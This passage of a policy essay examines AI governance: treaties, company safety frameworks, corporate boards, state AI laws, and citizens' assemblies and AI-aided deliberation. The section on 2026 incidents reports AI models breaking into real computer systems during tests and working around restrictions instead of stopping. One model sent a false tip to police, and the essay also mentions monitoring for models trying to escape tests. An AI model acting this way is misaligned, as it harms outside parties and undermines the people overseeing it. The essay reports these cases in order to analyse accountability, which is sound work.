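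Outsiders can partly make up for a lack of public pressure within a country. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese factories that were using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists and campaigners who could publish freely helped bring this about without any involvement from Chinese voters.

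AI training is harder to monitor from abroad than activities that release detectable gases. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are training a weapon or recommending videos. Inspectors would need access to the site or to records from the chips, which a secretive government may refuse. A democratic government might also find it easier to cheat if the public had stopped listening to the press and researchers, since exposure would do it less harm at home.

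### What governing by agreement costs

Voters authorise international agreements only weakly because many steps separate them from the final decision. Someone votes for a party, the party chooses ministers, the ministers send diplomats, and the diplomats may set up a committee that writes the technical rules. If members can later tighten those rules by majority vote, as under the Montreal Protocol, even a country's parliament may not have agreed to them. People can accept this fairly easily for a limit on a gas, but they may be less willing to let a committee in Geneva decide which AI models they can use.

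Ordinary people also have few ways to challenge the agreements their governments make. Nobody can sue a company just for breaking the Paris Call, and someone who objects to a UN report has no one in particular to complain to. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that international bodies could adopt the American practice of publishing draft rules for comment. That would help campaign groups and scientists, but a global body would face floods of fake letters, as American agencies do, but in many more languages.

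International bodies often answer to the wrong people. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally answered much more to its biggest donors than to the people its decisions affect. An AI agency that depended on the United States and China for money, chips and access to models could end up answering mainly to them. At the Barbados summit, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips, which would also help smaller countries check for themselves whether a model is safe.

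It is harder to decide how reversible an agreement should be. A pledge such as the Paris Call is easy to abandon, so it offers little protection, while a treaty with penalties for leaving could lock in a mistake for decades. If governments had to reaffirm an AI treaty every five years, as Buchanan and Keohane's idea of ongoing consent might suggest, parliaments could correct it as they learned more, but each renewal would also give a hostile campaign another chance to end it.

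## AI companies governing themselves

An AI company can change the rules for its own model in a day, while governments can take years to negotiate an AI treaty and years more to ratify it. The company's change applies wherever people use the model and doesn't require a vote, a court ruling or a diplomatic agreement, so the company could go on governing itself even if the public stopped following AI altogether. But it can also drop a rule in a day, so how well self-governance works depends a lot on whether anyone can prevent that.

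### Safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do about them. It typically works in four steps:

1. The company names a threshold, such as a model that could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
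2. It tests new models for that ability.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on answers about pathogens and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back.

Anthropic published an early framework in 2023 and first used the framework's third level of protection, ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude 4 You*, some of the measures made the model's weights harder to steal, and others narrowly targeted its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

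A company can change a framework it wrote itself. OpenAI's April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on. The argument is reasonable, but every developer has rivals and could use it to avoid holding a model back.

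An AI company's own staff do most of the safety checks on its models, along with any outside testers the company lets in. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

### Written principles for models

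Companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. These documents cover, for example, when a model should refuse a request and how it should discuss a political dispute. Developers use the text in training, for example by having a model grade draft answers against it and rewarding the better ones.

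A company can edit these principles whenever it likes. Outsiders can read the published text and question the model, but that is a weak check. If a model departs from its principles in one answer out of 10,000, a researcher who asks 500 questions has only about a 5% chance of seeing it happen. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 18 billion messages a week, that rate would mean about 1.8 million departures a week. The company can search real conversations for such failures, but outsiders usually can't.

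### Boards and trusts

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode still showed that a board can have the legal power to remove a chief executive but be unable to enforce the decision.

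OpenAI has since changed its structure. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the new structure is better than earlier proposals but says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

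Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust can now elect four of seven.

Anthropic's trust is a little like a central bank, since both exist to resist short-term pressure, and one trustee, Ben Bernanke, is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. But Congress wrote the Federal Reserve's mandate, and the Senate confirmed Bernanke as its chair. Anthropic's founders helped choose the trust's first members, and the trustees now choose their own successors. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement isn't public.

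When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the trust kept its right to elect a majority of the board. The seven founders hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, which lets them choose the remaining three directors. Anthropic warned in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*, 2026).

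This protects the company fairly well from investors who want faster releases. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a public mission against profit, so shareholders would find it harder to sue over a cautious decision. But a listed company still has to care about its share price, because it uses shares to raise money and pay staff. Anthropic's share price fell below the offer price within a week but was about 45% above it by 4 December, according to Fortune.

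Employees, many of whom own shares, may also have to settle disputes between the trust and the board. A board committee can reject one designated director the trust has chosen and put the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The trust can also lose its board majority through a vacancy. In October one of its four seats was empty, so its directors held three of six votes. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The trust could replace directors who made a bad decision, but by then the model might already have been released.

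### Audits and incident reports

An outside auditor checks whether a company keeps its promises. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor and, where no law requires access, also decides what the auditor may see. Accounting shows how this can go wrong. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed a year later in an accounting scandal, and Congress created a body to inspect the auditors of listed companies. AI auditors have no such inspectors and no agreed rules comparable to accounting standards.

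A government or the public can learn what went wrong from incident reports. If reporting is voluntary, the company decides what counts as an incident and when to report it. Voluntary reporting can make careful companies look bad. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year and finds 80% of them, while another has 200 and finds 10%. If both publish everything they find, the public sees 40 reports from the first and 20 from the second, so the company with four times as many incidents looks twice as safe.

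### Promises that have become law

Three American states have begun to turn these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers may change the framework, but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes similar duties in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits.

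OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord addresses some of the same issues but is not legally binding. Stan lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December.

| Measure | What it asks of the companies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
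| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, announce a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee | 31 January 2027 |

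The state laws make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework, but they leave most of the content to the company. A developer that promises less could therefore comply more easily. The fines are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for one that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3% of revenue. Congress could also suspend the state laws for three years by passing the draft bill to override them.

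President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start". Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. They also have no deadline for the auditors to finish.

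### What went wrong in 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic described the models' actions as misaligned but narrow, because they never stopped working on the exercise and sometimes tried to end it. But it also reported that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. The company published the transcript so that others could check its analysis.

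Anthropic reported more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

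In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip landed in spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic had published its first set of incidents that July, so it already knew its models could do unexpected things online.

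The new state laws would probably not have sped up the report. Their deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that takes two months to notice one isn't late. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and a false tip in a spam folder is none of these. Requiring companies to record what their models do online and search those records every week would have helped more.

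Anthropic deserves some credit for finding and publishing incidents that no regulator had reported. The public learned about OpenAI from the press instead. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, the staff responsible for spotting the danger did so, but the executives who could have acted on their warnings ignored them.

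### A discovery that nobody could explain

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

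The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that newer "post-quantum" encryption standards were safe. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

The public had already heard conflicting official accounts of the encryption flaws. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets.

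There is a strong case for keeping the methods secret, since publishing them could help criminals and foreign spies while people are still using the weak encryption. But outsiders then can't check whether the companies told the government promptly, or whether the public has time to switch. Better public debate would not solve this, because even a patient, open-minded and well-educated public couldn't give informed consent to the decision without the information that could do the damage.

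People can still agree in advance on a procedure for such cases. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A law on dangerous discoveries by AI could similarly set out whom a company must tell, who checks its claims, and when the details become public. It would have to allow much more than 90 days for flaws in cryptography, since replacing encryption across the internet takes years. In December, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after the US government briefed it, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), but no public rule required that briefing.

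### Learning about AI from AI companies

A voter who asks ChatGPT whether the RAISE Act is a good law is using the product of a company the act regulates. Google shows AI summaries to people who search for news about regulating Google. Carmakers and drug companies can buy advertisements and fund think tanks, but they have never run the services so many people use to look up the rules for cars and drugs.

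This kind of interference has already happened on a small scale. In February 2025, users found that the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok 3 included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. Users could spot it because the instructions were easy to extract from the chatbot, but a bias that came from training would have been harder to find.

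A chatbot with a hidden agenda changed few minds in Velez and colleagues' field experiment, but a chatbot could also be biased in its maker's favor without anyone at the company intending it. It might describe the drawbacks of an audit rule in detail and the benefits vaguely because the people who wrote its training examples thought about audits that way. Researchers could look for this bias by asking each major chatbot about a rule that would bind only its maker, then about the same rule for a rival. If ChatGPT consistently criticized the rule more when it applied to OpenAI, that would be good evidence of a conflict of interest.

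Governments that buy AI models also hand their developers some choices about values, a problem that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call normative centralization. On the day of the White House Accord, Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered site for reaching federal services. Suppose a woman who has lost a benefit asks such a site what to do. Congress has decided whether she can appeal, but the developer's principles may affect whether the answer encourages her to appeal, mentions free legal help, or just links to a form.

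An agency that anticipated such details could settle them in its contract. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also recommend buying from several developers, so that no single company's values spread through the whole government. But two people with the same problem might then get different advice.

Some people will prefer the developer's values to the government's. Opponents of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons were presumably glad when Anthropic turned down the Defense Department. They might feel differently if a company refused to help a government enforce its environmental laws. In both cases, a private company would be limiting an elected government, and voters could not remove the people who made that decision.

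### Asking the public

AI companies have tried to give their rules some input legitimacy by asking people what they want. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, reports that participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on one another's. Researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

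The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own but put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on it was less biased across nine social categories than the one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and about as good at language and maths. Participants voted on short statements without discussing them, so the exercise was closer to a poll than to deliberation. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

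Other companies have also tried to involve the public. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, then adopted some of the changes to its Model Spec that their answers suggested and rejected others. A forum that Meta ran with Stanford University in 2023 came closer to deliberation, because its 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small groups and questioned experts.

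In each case the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. None of the exercises let participants decide whether the company should train a more powerful model, or how quickly. People who think AI is developing too fast may care more about those decisions than about a chatbot's tone.

### Why companies struggle to slow down

The case for self-governance is that companies know their models best, have access to them before anyone else, and can act immediately. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built software that monitors for a model trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A US agency that wanted to require such software would normally have to publish a draft rule and collect comments first, and it might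 not know the software was possible.

Self-governance works much less well when a safety measure costs a company its lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers can each delay a model for six months of extra testing:

| | Rival delays | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company delays** | Earns $8 billion | Earns $4 billion |
| **Company rushes** | Earns $12 billion | Earns $6 billion |

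The company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $8 billion if both had delayed. Better knowledge of the risks doesn't solve this problem if most of the harm would fall on other people.

The two companies could agree to delay, but competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products, and such an agreement is hard to justify on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings.

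On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

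The subscribers have a point, because an agreement to slow down could also keep prices high and small competitors out. But companies usually have a right to lobby together for a law, and executives who publicly call for a slowdown may be doing that. Most of the experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify, for example, that companies may share details of a dangerous flaw but may not agree on release dates. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests would avoid the problem, since the companies would not need to agree with one another.

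### Where the companies' authority falls short

Nobody elected the people who write an AI company's safety framework, and no legislature gave them the job. Users who click to accept the terms of service are acquiescing at best, and their acceptance doesn't bind anyone else. The Philadelphia police had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's work, nor had anyone a more convincing false tip might have put under suspicion.

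Dissatisfied customers can put pressure on an AI company by switching to another chatbot. This works when a model is rude or unreliable, because customers notice. If a model might help someone else make a weapon, the pressure is hardly effective, since customers may never know and the victims may not be customers. People who object to a company's rules can complain to it, but they usually have no right to a reply or an independent hearing.

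Companies can correct mistakes quickly, which Collingridge would have favored, but they can abandon promises just as quickly. The state laws help by making companies publish changes. Someone still has to read the new version, understand what was removed, and object strongly enough for the company to care. In 2026, journalists, researchers and a few campaign groups did most of this.

Self-governance therefore needs an attentive public more than it seems to. A company with no regulator to fear keeps a burdensome promise partly because breaking it would cause embarrassment before customers, staff and politicians. If fewer people can tell a serious safety framework from a weak one, the company loses less by choosing the weak one. The framework might stay on its website for years, with regular updates and an auditor's name attached, while the company does less and less of what it promised.

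## Trials of citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation

If most people stop following AI policy closely, a small group could do some of the deliberating for them. A mini-public is a group of citizens, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, discuss it and report to whoever asked for their view. Giving 200 people good information and two free days is much easier than repairing a whole country's public debate, but it is harder to explain why everyone else should accept their decision.

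### From the lottery to the report

A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, who often meet over several weekends and write recommendations. A deliberative poll is shorter and mainly measures how discussion changes people's opinions. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since used it more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

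Stanford now runs many of these polls online. democracy.community describes one on California ballot measures, and the usual procedure is roughly this:

1. Organisers contact people at random and choose a group that resembles the population.
2. Everyone answers a survey, including a control group that will not deliberate.
3. Participants read a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
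4. Software sorts them into video groups of about ten and moderates the discussion.
5. Each group agrees on questions for experts who disagree with one another.
6. Participants and the control group answer the survey again.

The California poll was expected to take about a day and a half. Participants are paid, and organisers cover the cost of child or elder care.

Participants come from the general public, so they need some reason to judge better than other citizens. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* draws on Anthony Downs's idea of "rational ignorance", which holds that studying a policy is hardly worth the effort for someone whose vote is one among millions. In a group of ten, each person's view matters much more, and somebody may ask for the reasons behind it.

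Opinions can change a lot under these conditions. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend deliberating in Dallas. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) cites earlier research in which deliberative polling made people more optimistic about AI. Because participants get a balanced briefing and hear from rival experts, a shift in either direction is more informative than one that follows talking to a one-sided chatbot, though it does not prove that their judgment improved.

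### Why a lottery is hard to flood

Someone who wants to sway an open comment process can send thousands of letters under other people's names. In a lottery, the organisers decide whom to contact. For an online assembly in March 2024, Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, thousands of people volunteered, and organisers chose a group of 447 that matched the population, according to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time.

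Suppose, with invented figures, that a lobbyist secretly controls 1,000 of a country's 20 million phone numbers. The 200,000 messages would reach about ten of them. If all ten were among 4,000 volunteers for 447 places, they would win about one place. In an open consultation with 4,000 honest comments, the same lobbyist could send 1,000 fakes and make up a fifth of the total.

The one entrant the lobbyist got selected would also have to spend hours talking to strangers. A live deepfake might be able to do that on video, but organisers can check 447 identities individually and help people who lack documents. An agency handling 20,000 letters can't easily do the same.

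A lottery is much less useful against self-selection. If 4,000 of 200,000 people invited say yes, that 2% probably have more free time and more interest in politics than the rest. Organisers can correct for age or region more easily than for distrust of the government. Paying people to take part helps somewhat.

### Colorado's AI law and two British juries

In October 2025 Stanford held a deliberative poll on Colorado's AI Act, which covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, and what the law should require of developers and the organisations that use their systems.

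The Colorado groups were small. If researchers compared only the final answers, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points between the Colorado participants and their control group, or about 9 points in the national sample. Surveying the same people before and after makes the comparison more precise, but 52 people still give a legislature only weak evidence of what the state's residents want.

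That same month, Colorado's governor convened a separate working group, whose bargaining led to a new law. Business and technology groups were often on one side, with civil-rights and labour groups on the other. The working group met behind closed doors and agreed unanimously on a new framework, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026).

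Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that the legislature replaced the Act in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. The new version no longer requires companies to disclose how AI helps them make such decisions. The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that companies only have to tell people they are using AI and offer an appeal.

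Ordinary citizens might well have accepted the same compromise. But unlike the groups in the governor's room, the people in Stanford's video groups could not obstruct a bill. Stanford organised the poll, so no official had to explain why the law did or didn't follow the results.

A British trial had a clearer route into policy because a regulator helped commission it. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, worked with researchers on two five-day citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members. The jurors considered how much accuracy they would give up for an AI system that could explain its decisions. They preferred accuracy when the system was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients, but cared at least as much about explanations when it was used in hiring or criminal justice.

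The regulator was already preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions, which it published in 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre. The guidance says that the kind of explanation people need depends on the setting. Thirty-six people are too few to represent British opinion precisely, but they gave the regulator a distinction that a poll asking whether AI should be explainable would probably have missed.

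### Taiwan's opinion maps

Taiwan's best-known experiments used software called Polis. Users write short statements and vote on other people's by choosing agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support in every group.

This can produce a different winner from a simple majority. Suppose 800 users form one group and 200 another:

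| | Support in the large group | Support in the small group | Overall support | Product of the two groups' support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement A** | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.05 |
| **Statement B** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement A easily wins a majority vote, but multiplying the support in each group together puts Statement B far ahead. People who want to be heard therefore have a reason to write something their opponents can accept. But a vague statement may beat a clear one that a government needs to consider.

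In 2015 vTaiwan, a project linking civic volunteers and officials, used Polis to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber. Taxi drivers and Uber users disagreed about the company but agreed on matters such as insurance. Boston Global Forum's *Audrey Tang calls for AI to be trained in spirit of cooperation* (2026) notes that the online discussions led to legal revisions. Because participants chose to take part, Polis's opinion map showed agreement among them rather than across Taiwan's population.

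Taiwan's 2024 assembly added a lottery to select its members. The 447 members met in small online groups on 23 March to discuss how to use AI against false information and deepfakes, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*. A growing problem was deepfake advertisements in which famous people seemed to recommend investments. Members favoured measures such as requiring advertisers to verify their identity and making platforms liable for victims' losses.

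Tang says that more than 85% of the assembly's members were happy with the package, that the rest could live with it, and that deepfake investment scams later fell by more than 94%. The assembly probably deserves only part of the credit for that drop. The day before the assembly met, Taipei Times (2024) reported that the interior ministry was already drafting a special anti-fraud law. The government also introduced AI tools to detect fraud and a platform for reporting scam advertisements, which helped it remove over 180,000 of them, according to DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii.

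Tang's figure also covers only one type of fraud. In August 2025, Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, said the public was unlikely to be satisfied with progress against fraud so far (Taipei Times, 2025).

Even so, the assembly may have made it easier to pass the anti-fraud act, which large platforms disliked. Tang dates the act to July 2024, less than four months after the assembly. Officials could point to a cross-section of citizens who had considered the objections and still supported tough rules. Frazier (2026) notes in the introduction to an interview with Tang, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals.

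### The Habermas Machine

Polis finds statements that people already agree on. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of an AI system that writes such statements itself. They named it the Habermas Machine and tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain. It worked like this:

1. About five people each wrote an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
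2. A language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the drafts with the broadest predicted support.
3. Members ranked the best drafts and criticised the winner.
4. The language model revised it, and members chose a final version.

In one experiment, a randomly chosen participant also wrote statements for the group, and members preferred the machine's version 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and an online assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population produced a similar result.

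The machine's 56-to-44 advantage over an untrained volunteer is modest, and a skilled mediator might have done better. Its bigger advantage is scale, because 10,000 people in groups of five would need 2,000 human mediators. But the machine didn't check facts, and group members never spoke to one another. It also selected wording for people's approval, which is risky given that chatbots earned better ratings for promoting conspiracies.

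Later work tested the approach outside the laboratory. Between April and July 2024, Andrew Konya and colleagues used language models and a ranking method similar to Polis's with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The peacebuilders agreed on joint statements, including demands to world leaders, that at least 84% of each side supported. Because the participants already worked for peace, a random group of Israelis and Palestinians would probably have agreed on much less.

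Other tools help people think without writing their conclusions for them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a chatbot asked people to spell out the arguments for a position but supplied no facts. People took less extreme positions afterwards. Their arguments did not improve, so the change apparently came from getting better at seeing other perspectives. In another experiment, AI suggested more polite wording during partisan arguments, which improved the conversations without changing people's views on policy.

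Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have said from AI that generates the agreement. The Habermas Machine is hard to classify because it writes the text, but the members criticise it and vote. Whether that is enough probably depends on how carefully they read. Someone tired after two rounds may approve a fluent paragraph without noticing that it omits their main point.

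### Do people outside the room accept it?

The best experimental evidence suggests that a mini-public's effect on political support depends on whether the government follows its recommendations. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere used a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians to compare reactions to different ways of making a decision. Political support tended to be higher when the government fully adopted a mini-public's recommendations than when politicians decided alone, but it was lowest when the government ignored the recommendations.

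A weak promise to act on an assembly's proposals can be worse than no promise. During France's climate convention of 2019–20, President Macron promised to pass on the 150 members' proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. Members later gave the government's response very low marks.

Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch asked 1,850 Germans about discussions run by people or by AI. Respondents were less willing to join the AI-run discussions and expected them to be worse. They may change their minds after trying one, but a government that uses AI to involve more people could at first discourage some of them from taking part.

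Citizens' assembly proposals have had mixed results in real votes. In 2004, an assembly of 160 British Columbians spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one. About 58% of voters supported it in a 2005 referendum, just short of the required 60%. Support fell to 39% in a second vote four years later, long after the assembly had ended.

In Oregon, small citizen panels write a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 a panel voted 21 to 3 against a measure for longer prison sentences. In an experiment, reading the panel's page made voters much less likely to support the measure. It still passed with 57% of the vote, but many voters had probably never seen the page.

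Oregon's design partly meets Lafont's objection that citizens should not have to defer blindly, because voters get the panel's reasons and still make the decision. But it relies on the wider public to read and weigh a page of arguments, and that ability may be declining.

### Cost, speed and scale

France's climate convention had a budget of roughly €5.4 million, or about €36,000 per member. An online deliberative poll is much cheaper, and AI lowers the cost further by moderating groups and by translating and summarising what people say. Enríquez and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of quality has fallen about tenfold a year.

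AI does not make participants' time cheaper. Even if the AI were free, paying 50,000 people $20 an hour for twelve hours would cost $12 million and involve only about one American adult in 5,000. A vote of 447 randomly chosen people is accurate to within about five percentage points, so a larger group adds little precision. A better reason to enlarge the group is to give more citizens practice at deliberating, but even 50,000 participants fall far short of broad informed consent.

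The EU's Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021–22 tried to combine in-depth deliberation with wide participation. It had four panels of 200 citizens chosen by lot, 700,000 participants at events and 5 million visitors to its website, according to Fortune (2023). Only the 800 panel members went through anything like the full deliberative process. Visiting the website required little deliberation, and its visitors were about 1% of the EU's population.

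Mini-publics are also too slow for emergencies. The US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 three days after its release, and nobody could recruit and brief a fair sample of citizens in that time. Citizens could decide beforehand what level of risk justifies withdrawing a model and how much the government must then disclose. Officials would apply that policy in an emergency, and a later panel could review how they applied it.

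### Who can steer the outcome

The organizers of a mini-public choose the question, the briefing and the experts, so even a balanced debate can leave out the most important decisions, as happened in the AI companies' own public exercises. To limit the organizers' control, a committee drawn from opposing sides can approve the briefing, and participants can have the right to call their own witnesses or change the question.

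AI summaries make steering harder to notice, even when nobody intends it. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. Software might merge those 200 into a general "community impact" category. Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries underrepresented minority views and changed with the order of the comments.

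A spot check might miss the problem, because an auditor who reads 100 of the 10,000 comments at random has a 13% chance of finding none that mention the neighbourhood. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the software classified their own contributions, so that they can object. Organisers could also shuffle the comments, summarise them again and look for anything that disappears.

A company whose model summarises a debate about AI rules has an interest in the result. Weinberg warns that a few private firms control most of the infrastructure for these discussions and that public bodies often lack the staff to audit them. No international standard covers the tools. Open-source software and a second summary from a rival company's model would help, though the two models could share a bias.

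### A sample of the public, or a public?

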